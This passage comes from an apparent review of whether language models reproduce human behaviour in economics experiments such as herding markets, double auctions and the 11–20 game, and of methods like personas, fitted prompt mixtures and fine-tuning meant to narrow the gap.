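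P(buy | value 100) = 0.1425 × 0.7 + 0.8575 × 1/3 = 0.386

P(buy | value 0) = 0.1425 × 0.3 + 0.8575 × 1/3 = 0.329

The first purchase raises the price from 50 to 100 × 0.386 / (0.386 + 0.329), or 54. In the first treatment, it would have gone to 70. A trader with a signal knows that there is news, so the earlier purchases tell them much more than they tell the market maker. After two purchases, the treatments compare as follows:

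| | First treatment | Second treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 84.5 | 57.9 |
| Expected value with a white signal | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| Expected value with a blue signal | 70.0 | 68.6 |
| Best choice with a blue signal | Sell | Buy |

The price is 57.9 if the market maker never revises the 15%. If the market maker revised it after each trade, the price would be about 60, and herding would still be best.

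The professionals seldom herded in the first treatment, as theory predicts, but some traded against the crowd. In the second treatment, they herded more often, though less than theory predicts, and stopped trading against the crowd. In both treatments, they sometimes chose not to trade when they should have traded according to theory.

### Thirty-two simulated traders

Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated the experiment in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played all 32 traders, with no mixing of models within a market, and they averaged the results. The prompts included the earlier trades and each trader's own past decisions and reasons. The figures below come from the revised paper, Hansen and Lee (2026), which uses the same four models, though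 they were more than a year old by then.

| Decision | People, first treatment | Models, first treatment | People, second treatment | Models, second treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy on white, sell on blue | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Same trade on both, with the majority (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
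| Same trade on both, against the majority (contrarian) | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Same trade on both, no majority to follow | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Don't trade on either | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Buy on blue, sell on white (error) | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee call the decisions in the first row "rational", which is misleading for the second treatment. Herding was the more profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions there, but they never herded. People didn't do much better, herding in only about a tenth of the cases where it was more profitable.

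The human shares for herding and contrarian trading are estimates that Hansen and Lee simulated, because the original paper doesn't give enough detail to calculate them. Their estimate includes some contrarian trading in the second treatment, where Cipriani and Guarino reported that it disappeared, so the true share of herding may be higher. People and models differed more in how often they declined to trade than in how often they herded. People declined to trade on at least one signal in about a third of their decisions in both treatments, while the models almost always traded in the second.

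The choice of human subjects could also matter. Cipriani, De Filippis and colleagues found that professional traders did not produce the bubbles seen among students in earlier experiments and were better at combining private information.

### Valuing the asset at 70 or 30

The models' written reasons suggest that they never herded because they ignored earlier trades. In most of them, the model valued the asset from its signal alone, at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one. In one market, the price was 62 after four purchases, one sale and one decision not to trade. Claude 3.7 calculated that selling on a blue signal would earn about 32. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even after a blue signal, so selling would lose about 21 on average.

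The same mistake can explain most of the rise from 61% in the first treatment to 97% in the second, without any change in the models' reasoning. In the first treatment, the price is 50 when purchases and sales are equal, 70 when there is one more purchase, and 84.5 when there are two more. A trader who values the asset at 70 or 30, depending on its signal, follows either signal at a price of 50. At 70, it expects no profit from buying on a white signal, and at 84.5 it sells on either signal, which makes it a contrarian. In the second treatment, the price passes 70 only when purchases exceed sales by six, so the same trader nearly always follows its signal.

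Llama 3 was an exception. It followed its signals in 98% of decisions even in the first treatment and rarely gave the simple 70-or-30 calculation as its reason.

Hansen and Lee suggest that trading based on such models could lead to fewer bubbles. That may be true when models trade on people's behalf, because traders who follow their own signals keep adding information to the price. But as simulations of people, the models match human behavior poorly in both treatments. A researcher who used them to study how uncertainty about news causes herding would find no herding.

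### Telling the models to herd

In a further version, Hansen and Lee used the prompt to tell the model whenever herding was the best choice, and whether to buy or sell. They describe this as guiding the models towards profit-maximising decisions, which understates how much help the models received. Herding in the second treatment then rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and the average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experimental currency.

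This mainly tests whether the models follow advice. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 made the same trade on both signals in 87.5% of decisions, exactly the share in which herding was optimal and the prompt recommended it. The two shares were also almost equal for Claude 3.7, at 63% and 64%. Nova Pro never herded and instead declined to trade on one of the signals.

A general instruction to maximise profit had almost no effect. Hansen and Lee told one "rational" persona to use all available information to maximise its payoff, and described another as a professional trader trained to maximise profits for a firm. Neither herded in more than 0.1% of decisions in the second treatment. In the first treatment, a persona described as a typical human, driven partly by greed and fear, followed its signals in 90% of decisions, compared with 59% for the "rational" persona and 46% for actual people.

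The models also behaved much the same whether the experimental currency was worthless or worth a million pounds per unit. Extending the second treatment from 8 to 20 rounds produced no herding.

The colours of the signals had a much larger effect. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the models followed their signals in 99% of decisions in the second treatment. When the researchers swapped the two colours, the share fell to 51%, almost exactly the human figure with neutral colours. But no single model was anywhere near 51%:

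| Model | Followed both signals | Other decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 | 100% | None |
| Nova Pro | 100% | None |
| Llama 3 | 3% | Half were the same trade on both signals, and most of the rest followed only one |
| Claude 3.5 | 0% | Bought on bad news and sold on good news every time |

Hansen and Lee take this as evidence that the models have absorbed human associations with colour, which is plausible. They expect the swapped colours to affect people too, but they have no human results for this version. People made errors in 0.5% of decisions with neutral colours, so it would be surprising if the swapped colours made them get every trade backwards, as Claude 3.5 did.

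### Models that herd more than people

Other experiments show the opposite of Hansen and Lee's result. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. The new study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each market with social influence, 720 copies of one model chose songs in turn and saw how many recommendations each song had so far.

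Seeing the counts shifted the models' choices, on average, about nine times as much as it shifted people's when the songs were in random order, and four times as much when the most popular came first. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted by popularity. In 15 of the 16 human markets, the songs' popularity moved back towards their own appeal over time, but this did not happen consistently among the models.

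The comparison is rough because the models read lyrics while people listened to music, and each model had to assess exactly four songs. But the contrast with the Federal Reserve experiment suggests that models don't have one general tendency to herd. The prompt in that experiment gave the accuracy of the private signal, which made it easy to calculate a value without looking at anyone else's trades. The song market offered no such number, and the recommendation counts were the clearest figures available. Also, unlike in an asset market, copying others didn't raise the price.

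A simulation can also fail because the traders who go first behave unlike people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) discusses a purchase experiment in which some buyers know a product's quality and others have to infer it, partly from the waiting time that earlier purchases create. The paper points out that if the simulated informed buyers choose erratically, the waiting time indicates little about quality. The uninformed buyers may then appear unable to learn from others because the waiting time gives them little to learn from.

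### Popularity that reduces buying

People may also buy a stock just because it has caught their attention. According to LeCompte, Mark Seasholes and Guojun Wu found in Shanghai trading data that individual investors bought stocks for the first time after those stocks hit their daily upper price limit. In *Too Smart to be Human*, Garcia (2026) tested whether language models respond to popularity in the same way. The simulated investors' buying fell by 45% when stocks went viral.

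*Online Appendix 1* appears to describe the same experiment, in which 96 simulated investors could trade Apple, Nvidia, AMC and GameStop for 252 days. GPT-4o mini decided which stocks to research, and GPT-4.1 mini made the trades. AMC and GameStop went viral for a third of the investors on day 60 and for another third on day 120, with mentions rising from a few hundred to at least 45,000. The last third were a control group and never saw the change.

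Each investor had one of six personas, and some of these make the average hard to interpret. One was told to avoid viral stocks and another to avoid AMC and GameStop, so a population with different proportions of these personas could have produced a different average. The persona told that it follows the crowd and fears missing out barely changed its buying, although Garcia had expected a strong response.

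Buying fell most, by almost ten percentage points, for the "dividend seeker", the persona told to avoid AMC and GameStop. If it followed its instructions, it wasn't buying those two stocks before they went viral, so the fall must have come from Apple and Nvidia. The formula in the appendix also seems to count purchases of any stock. The 45% may therefore partly measure a general reluctance to trade, whereas the human finding is about buying the stock that attracts attention.

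Trading costs are another possible cause. The crowd-following persona mentioned a negative expected return after a surge in transaction costs in 61% of its explanations for not trading. If costs rose when the stocks went viral, the experiment can't fully separate the effects of popularity and higher costs. The investors did not interact, and their trades could not affect prices, which followed random paths, so early purchases could not attract later ones and create a buying frenzy. The experiment also had no human subjects facing the same screens and costs.

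Garcia's explanation is that training text contains more advice on how people should invest than descriptions of how they do, and much of that advice warns against hype. The simulated investors also showed no disposition effect, unlike those of Ouyang and Sui, and tended to cut their losses, as such advice recommends. But CFA Institute (2026) notes that models often make more confident and optimistic forecasts for large companies, because these get more media coverage and so models have more text about them. Popularity in the training data may therefore make a model more likely to favour a stock, even if a sudden burst of popularity in the prompt does not.

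## Why the simulated markets diverge

Human subjects' results are far from the predictions of economic theory in some of the seven cases and close to them in others. The last column of this table uses the four meanings of "replicates" given at the start: the same average, the same direction of effect when a rule changes, the same spread of behaviour, and the same path over time.

| Case | People | Theory | Simulated subjects | What matches |
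| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum game | Offer about 40%, mostly reject 20% or less | Offer almost nothing, accept anything | Offers and cut-offs bunch at a few values | Average, for some models |
| Sealed-bid and clock auctions | Overbid, but less with a clock | Bid one's value in second-price and clock auctions | Mostly underbid in second-price auctions, but less with a clock | Direction |
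| Double auction | Approach equilibrium within a few rounds | Six trades at $2.00 | Too few trades or scattered prices | Average price for GPT-5.4, path in part for GPT-5.4 mini |
| Forecasting with two kinds of feedback | Settle under negative feedback, often swing under positive | 60 in both markets | Same contrast, with less variety | Direction, path in part |
| Forecasting with bubbles | Bubbles in five of six groups | 60, or a bubble growing by 5% a round | Most models always form bubbles or never do | Average overpricing, for a few models |
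| Asset market | Average price of 31 | 14 | Near 14, or small bubbles | Path in outline, on a smaller scale |
| Herding | Herd sometimes, but less than they should | Herd only when news is uncertain | Never herd | None |

The spread of behavior among human subjects is the hardest feature for language models to match. The best candidate for a match is text-davinci-002's acceptance curve in the ultimatum game, but the model's training data probably included descriptions of that game.

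### Are the models too rational?

A common explanation is that language models work out the answer theory gives, while people rely on habits, feelings and rules of thumb. This fits the asset market, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the price near 14 in one study while people paid more than twice as much. It also fits the ultimatum game, where GPT-4's responders, when given examples in the prompt, accepted low offers that many people refuse. It doesn't fit GPT-4's proposers, who mostly offered far more than theory predicts.

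Results from the double auction contradict the explanation that models diverge from people because they are more rational. People approach equilibrium in this market, so more rational traders should do so at least as reliably, but copies of GPT-5.4 completed only about half of the expected trades. Struski and colleagues note that Wang, Xu and Zhang also found, in a 2025 study, that larger models trade less like people. But a model that trades less like people can be closer to theory in an asset market and further from it in a double auction, so this pattern doesn't show that more capable models always trade closer to theory.

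The two markets require different abilities. In the asset market, the prompt contains everything a trader needs to calculate the value of 14. If all the traders do the calculation, the price can be right from the first round. In Smith's double auction, the equilibrium price depends on 22 reservation prices, and each trader sees only one, so even a trader who knows the theory of supply and demand can't calculate the equilibrium price of $2.00. Traders have to reveal the missing information through bids, asks and trades.

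*Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) points out that human markets converge even when there are few traders and they know nothing about overall supply and demand. It adds that in many theoretical models, this convergence comes from the traders' sophistication rather than the market's rules. GPT-5.4's results suggest that sophisticated traders are not enough to make a market converge.

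Holding out for a better price, as GPT-5.4 does, may be reasonable for a single trader. Suppose a buyer with a reservation price of $3.00 can buy now at $2.60 or hold out for $2.00. Buying now earns 40 cents and holding out earns $1.00 if it succeeds, so holding out earns more on average if its chance of success is above 40%. GPT-5.4's markets had about three trades a round, so a buyer's chance of trading was about 27% if all 11 buyers were equally likely to trade, or 50% if only the six who trade in equilibrium were. These estimates fall on either side of 40%, so it is unclear whether holding out benefits a single buyer, but when everyone does it, the market loses between a third and two-thirds of the possible gains.

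The herding experiment shows a similar gap between calculating and learning from others. The models ignored earlier trades even when following them was optimal in theory, so excessive rationality doesn't explain their behavior there either.

### Depth of reasoning in the 11–20 game

Game theorists use level-k reasoning to describe how far a player thinks about other players. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. A level-1 player gives the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player gives the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

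*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game in which each choice corresponds to one level. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The level-0 choice is 20, the largest sum. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on.

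A request of 20 always earns 20, so in equilibrium every other request that players use must also earn 20 on average. A request of 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the share of players who request 20, so that share must be 5%. The same reasoning gives the other shares. The table compares these shares with the choices of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, and the last column shows what each request would earn on average against those students.

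| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Students | Average earnings against the students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

About three-quarters of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, and most of them explained their choice as one to three steps of reasoning. Those who chose a number below 17 often said they had guessed.

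Gao, Burtch and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to this game from each of eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus (*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Most of the more advanced models requested 19 or 20, but GPT-3.5's answers varied more than people's.

These models were not excessively rational. A request of 19 or 20 earns about 20 against the students, while a request of 17 earns 23. Requesting 19 or 20 is also a poor choice for a model playing against a copy of itself, because if both request 19, either could switch to 18 and earn 38.

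When the rules changed so that a request of 20 could also win the bonus if the other player requested 11, people chose 19 more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers. Some models' explanations contained simple errors, such as the claim that the bonus went to the player who requested one shekel more.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can reason much further. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They changed the payoffs of the 11–20 game so that the published answer was no longer right. Players requested between 50 and 70, and got the largest bonus for asking for two less than their opponent. Zhang and Sarkar also adapted two other known games and built a new five-player game, the ring game, in which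 the best response sometimes goes up and sometimes down.

In one condition, the prompt described how many steps ahead the opponent was thinking, and the correct answer required between one and ten steps. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to infer the number of steps from them. The table shows how often the four models gave exactly the right answer. For the second condition, it includes only the most consistent opponents.

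| Game | Model knows the opponent's depth | Model infers it from past choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 1–3% |

In an all-pay auction, losing bidders also pay their bids. In the Nash demand game, two players claim shares of a fixed sum. The models had little trouble calculating a best response in either game when they knew the opponent's depth of reasoning. They did far worse when they had to learn about the opponent from its behaviour, although most of their wrong answers in the all-pay auction were only one level off.

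This is more direct evidence than the contrast between the asset market and the double auction, because the same models played the same games and only the source of information changed. But the modified 11–20 game shows that the difficulty isn't universal. Zhang and Sarkar have no human results, so people might find the same inferences just as hard.

### Players with a fixed depth

A player's level of reasoning can also change during a game as players learn about each other. In a June 2026 working paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo argues that language models pick a level that suits the type of game and stick to it. The study used only Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

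One of its two games was the beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should choose 33, someone who expects 33 should choose 22, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. People's first guesses average about 37 and spread over several levels of this reasoning, but each Qwen model chose mostly one or two numbers. The largest model chose 44.4 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.3.

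The other was a public goods game, which four people play for ten rounds. Each player receives 20 tokens a round and can put some into a common pot, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, while the group gains. In the human data, players started by contributing about half their tokens, and contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. With models of every size, contributions rose slightly on average.

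Yet when Teo asked the largest model directly, it responded to others' contributions much as people do. For each extra token that the others contributed on average, it added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate if others do. Its behavior over ten rounds still did not resemble people's, just as GPT-5.4's sensible single offers did not produce an efficient market.

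Describing models as players with a fixed depth fits these games but not language models in general. In the forecasting market with bubbles, Saxena and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash gave up their forecasts of 60 and followed the trend when the other forecasters did. Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark in which more capable models, unlike the Qwen models, stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end.

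### Do models compute only the rational baseline?

A month earlier, Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, had turned the "too rational" explanation into a formal proposal:

Human decision = strategic baseline + δ

Model decision = strategic baseline

The baseline is what the standard theory of the game prescribes, and δ is people's systematic departure from it, which occurs because they can't do the full calculation. Teo argues that a language model doesn't need to do the calculation for well-known games, because its training text contains the solution. The model retrieves the answer and so avoids the limits that produce δ in people. If Teo is right, simulated subjects should be reliable wherever δ is small, and prompts or further training should not be able to close the gap between simulated and human behavior where δ is larger.

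The proposal is purely theoretical, but the double auction provides a test. None of the three models that Struski and colleagues tested fully converged, even though Smith's market should be one of the safest places to replace people with models. It is one of the best-known experiments in economics, and people's prices come close to the theoretical prediction, so δ is small.

Textbooks give the outcome of a double auction but not the moves that lead to it. Nobody can look up the right bid for a buyer who knows only her own reservation price, so the model has to work out its own moves, and Teo expects models to make errors of their own in games whose solutions they can't retrieve. A defender could fairly make this point, but the proposal would then no longer cover most markets in which traders have private information and have to learn from each other, which are the ones experimenters most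 want to simulate.

Results from simpler games also count against the proposal. Theory predicts offers near zero in the ultimatum game, but most simulated proposers offer far more. In Teo's own June experiments, the largest Qwen model chose 44.4 in the beauty contest, where the equilibrium is zero. The models also contributed to the common pot, though theory predicts that they would give nothing.

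Teo reviews 15 earlier studies and finds that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. These tendencies can conflict, since a fairer offer in the ultimatum game is further from equilibrium. The proposal also allows the baseline to be a level-k prediction when equilibrium is an implausible guide to behaviour. Unless researchers fix the baseline before an experiment, they can choose one afterwards to fit many different results.

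### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing models is a weak way to find causes, because two models differ in size, training data and training method at the same time. Experiments that change one condition and hold the rest constant give better evidence.

| Possible cause | What researchers changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of one model | Mixed six models in a forecasting market | Bubbles in about half of the markets, instead of nearly all or none |
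| Reasoning before answering | Switched it off in Qwen3-14B | Bubbles disappeared |
| Training that favours one answer | Compared versions of Qwen 2.5 with and without instruction tuning | Different average, same spread |
| Contamination | Altered the payoffs of the ultimatum game | Only one of 12 models adjusted correctly |
| Wording of the prompt | Swapped the colours of good and bad news | Some models reversed their trades |
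| Memory | Showed forecasters more of their own explanations | Prices settled in one market, but little changed in another |
| Turn limit | Nothing so far | Unknown |
| No real stakes | Only the stated value of the currency | Almost no change |

Intervention experiments suggest that copying, reasoning, wording and, in some markets, memory contribute to the divergence. The evidence on training is mixed, and the effects of turn limits and real stakes are still only inferred.

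### Copies share their errors

In a market, the errors of different traders can cancel out, but only if they are different errors. Suppose each of *n* forecasters makes an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the average error is then:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, averaging six forecasts reduces the error variance by 83%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging six reduces it by only 8%, and averaging a thousand by only 10%. The shared part of the error remains in a price based on the average forecast, however many copies of the model there are.

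Human forecasters in the markets with two kinds of feedback shared much of their error too. Researchers haven't published a comparable figure for models, so the size of the difference between humans and models is unknown.

Saxena and colleagues showed with mixed-model markets that variety among traders can change the outcome. Teo increased variety by pooling answers from Qwen models with different sizes and settings. This raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 for a single configuration to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Higher temperatures mainly scattered the answers around the same number.

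Using copies of one model can't explain every divergence. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B all tended to bid too low in second-price auctions, so mixing them would not have produced the human tendency to bid too high. Nor can the use of copies explain why a single model playing the responder in the ultimatum game applies a cut-off that few people use.

### Training for one good answer

Developers train commercial models to give answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer one kind of answer, the model may learn to give it almost every time, even where people would disagree. Gao and colleagues cite research from 2023 showing that such training significantly reduces the variety of a model's output. They also found that Claude 3 Opus explained its high requests in the 11–20 game as a way of being fair to the other player, which may be an example of the training influencing content.

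Teo's comparison is closer to an experiment, because the two versions of each Qwen model differ mainly in this later training. The tuned versions contributed more in the first round of the public goods game, but the spread of their contributions was practically the same. The training therefore did not narrow the spread, at least in this game and this family of models. The narrow spread of other models may come from other parts of their training.

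Asking for reasoning can also make the spread of a model's answers less like the spread of human answers. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models with a 2010 survey in which Koreans said how they would buy instant noodles under 12 promotions. The models matched the human distributions less closely when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, and less closely still when it prescribed a structure for that reasoning. This was a consumer survey rather than a market, and reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-14B in the bubble experiment.

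### Contamination explains matches better than mismatches

Gao and colleagues asked each of their models 100 times to reproduce the instructions of two games. The models succeeded in 75% to 100% of attempts for the beauty contest, but almost never for the 11–20 game. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, while most of these models reasoned less deeply than people in the 11–20 game. Memory of published work is a plausible reason for the difference, but the games also differ in other ways.

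Changing the payoffs is a more direct test. Besides Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, Zhang and Sarkar cite two studies from 2026. In one, models did much worse when random payoffs replaced those of named games. In the other, models kept playing the familiar strategy after the researchers changed the payoffs and the equilibrium.

Contamination can therefore make a model look human or rational when it is repeating a known result. Removing it would expose these false matches, but it would not by itself make models match people, because contamination does less to explain why they fail to. The noodle survey was never public, so the models are unlikely to have seen it, and they still missed the spread in how many packs people would buy. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far from the human answers as a rule that ignored the promotion and always gave the overall human distribution.

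### Instructions, limits and stakes

The same change to a prompt can make a model behave more like people in one task and less like them in another. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reran 12 human studies with ten models and four ways of describing the participant. It scored from 0 to 1 how likely it was that the models and the people showed the same effect. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a detailed backstory instead of no description raised its score from 0.50 to 0.67 in studies of individual judgement, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 in strategic games.

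Gao and colleagues found that the language of the prompt changed how models played the 11–20 game, even though the rules were the same. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English, while GPT-3.5 shifted towards intermediate depths. Some of the divergence from human behaviour in any one study may therefore come from the prompt, and might change with a different one.

The turn limit is an obvious possible cause of the divergence in the double auction, but Struski and colleagues did not try a longer round or a final call. The lack of real stakes is harder to test, because nobody can pay a model in a way that matters to it as money matters to a person. Hansen and Lee varied the stated value of their currency, but this tested only the effect of a statement about money. Stakes did matter for people in Smith's fourth experiment. But the students in his first market came close to equilibrium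 without payment, so the absence of money alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4 did not.

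## Bringing simulated subjects closer to people and correcting what remains

Researchers can try to make simulated subjects answer more like people by changing the prompt, the training or the kind of model. They can also accept imperfect answers, measure the error on a small human sample and subtract it. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the first approach is useful for exploring ideas, but that only the second can support firm conclusions about people, and only under stated assumptions.

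A repair would be most valuable for a market experiment that nobody has yet run with people. It therefore has to work on tasks its designers did not fit it to, including when subjects react to one another.

### Personas

Liu and colleagues found that backstories helped Gemini 3 Flash in some studies and hurt it in others. They also built up personas in steps and averaged the effect of each step over all ten of their models and 45 findings from the 12 human studies. Telling a model to act as a human participant slightly lowered its agreement with people. Adding an age, gender and occupation raised agreement by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a life story made almost no difference on average, because it improved the match on 15 findings and worsened it on 11.

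The personas did little to make the size of effects match those in people. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and unrelated effects would score 0, the best combination of model and persona reached 0.29. The format of a persona can also matter. In their noodle survey, Moon and colleagues got a closer match with a structured list of attributes than with a prose description.

The studies in this benchmark include strategic games but no markets. Hansen and Lee tried personas in their herding experiment, which used a market, and the "typical human" persona behaved less like people than the "rational" one did.

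A set of personas can also produce a human-looking average for the wrong reason. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 sixteen personas that combined an age group with traits such as agreeable or competitive. The personas played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Average cooperation in the first round fell within Nakajima's preset target range of 36% to 63% in three versions of the game (43%, 43% and 51%) and just below it in a fourth (35%).

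But the eight personas with mostly cooperative traits cooperated 51 to 72 percentage points more often than the other eight. The average therefore depended heavily on Nakajima's choice to split the personas evenly between the two groups. With twelve cooperative personas and four competitive ones, the average would have been much higher.

Passing the check also revealed little about how the personas respond to a change in the rules. A higher chance of another round gives players more reason to cooperate. When Nakajima raised that chance from 10% to 90%, cooperation rose by about 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of 33. In a separate test without personas, rewording and moving one sentence raised cooperation from 0 of 40 to 37 of 40.

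### Instructions from theory, fitted to human data

A researcher who tries enough prompts will find one that matches the human data. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of people who offer between $6 and $9 when splitting $20. A prompt that tells the model to pick a number between 6 and 9 would match those offers perfectly, but it would be useless if the sum were $5. The prompt "You are self-interested but fair" might work for both sums.

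Their method is to write prompts based on a theory, find the mixture of prompts that best fits the results of one human experiment, and check that mixture on other experiments. They started with the 11–20 game, in which GPT-4o with no special instructions requested 19 in 87% of its answers, while people mostly chose 17 or 18.

Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which described how many steps ahead a player thinks. They ran each one 100 times and calculated the mixture that came closest to the choices of the 108 students in the original study. In that mixture, 47% of the weight went to a player who thinks one to three steps ahead, and 34% to one who thinks anywhere from zero to five steps ahead. Most of the rest went to players who pick a low number at random or take the largest guaranteed sum.

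They then used the same mixture, unchanged, in two variants of the game. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human answers, a measure that is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

| Game | GPT-4o without instructions | GPT-4o with the fitted mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, used for fitting | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Variant in which asking for less costs little | 0.93 | 0.15 |
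| Variant in which 20 also wins the bonus against 11 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

For comparison, they fitted mixtures of prompts with no connection to strategic thinking. A mixture of twenty historical figures put 89% of its weight on Julius Caesar and fit hardly better than no instructions. Ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17" matched the original game perfectly but failed on both variants. This is good evidence that the theory contributed to the result.

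The fitted mixture also predicted people's choices in games that did not exist when Manning and Horton built it. In four such games with 955 online participants, it reduced the error by 53% to 73%. Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, the mixture assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o assigned them without instructions.

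It also outperformed Nash equilibrium by a factor of 1.38 and the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard behavioural theory, by a factor of 1.48. These ratios suggest that GPT-4o without instructions predicted people's behaviour slightly worse than Nash equilibrium did, so part of the 1.54 comes from a weak starting point.

This repair has the strongest evidence in this section that it carries over to unfamiliar tasks. But all of these games are one-shot, so each player picks a number without seeing anyone else's choice or learning from earlier rounds. Manning and Horton expect the approach to extend to settings with several interacting subjects, but these experiments don't test that. A market would also need different prompts, because a player's depth of reasoning doesn't determine how she updates a forecast after a price rise.

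### Training on human choices

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on records of what people chose. Each step raises the probability that the model gives to the choice a person made. The usual measure of error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is that probability.

A model scores best on this measure when its spread of answers matches people's. If 70% of people accept an offer and 30% reject it, a model that assigns those probabilities has an average error of 0.61, while one that assigns 99% and 1% has an average error of 1.39. The second model would do better on the "Turing test" that Mei and colleagues used, because it nearly always gives the most common answer.

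In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. Hullman and colleagues describe how the team tested it on participants whose answers it had not seen and on experiments left out of its training. The team also had Centaur continue from its own earlier answers instead of the person's. This test is more relevant to a market, where a simulated subject has no human answers to continue from, so its mistakes can build up.

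Akaash Kolluri and colleagues, also in 2025, fine-tuned models on social science experiments and argued for comparing whole distributions of answers. Both projects measured how well a model predicts individual responses. Accurate predictions of these responses don't show what happens when copies of the model trade with each other and their decisions set the price.

Fine-tuning does not always change a model's usual behavior either. According to Manning and Horton, Gao and colleagues tried fine-tuning and several kinds of prompt on the 11–20 game, and the models still mostly requested 19.

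### Models that return a probability for each option

If a decision model gives one offer a probability of 40%, a researcher can treat this as a prediction that 40% of people would make that offer. Saxena and colleagues tested whether such predictions match the spread of human answers, comparing ten decision models with eight language models.

For the economic games, they measured the match with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers would have to move. Suppose ten people share 100 points, and five offer 50, three offer 40 and two offer 20. Their average offer is 41. Three simulated groups of ten compare with them as follows:

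| Simulated offers | Average offer | Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten offer 50 | 50 | 9 |
| All ten offer 41 | 41 | 9 |
| Five offer 50 and five offer 30 | 40 | 5 |

In the first row, three of the offers have to move by 10 points and two by 30, for a total of 90 points, or 9 per offer. The second group has exactly the right average but is no closer to people, while the third has a slightly wrong average but fits much better.

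On this measure, decision models came closer to people than language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons, and the remaining one showed no significant difference. These comparisons cover only the four decision models that score highest on a general index of decision-making. Saxena and colleagues tested each of the four with two answer formats against ten language-model set-ups, made up of eight language models and a second reasoning setting for two of them.

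This result arises more because the language models fit people poorly than because the decision models fit them well. The best of the four decision models was closer to people than a rule that spreads its answers evenly, but only by 2.4% of the answer range. Another, Jev, was further from people than that rule in both formats. The language models also matched the most common human answer better than the decision models did in all 80 comparisons.

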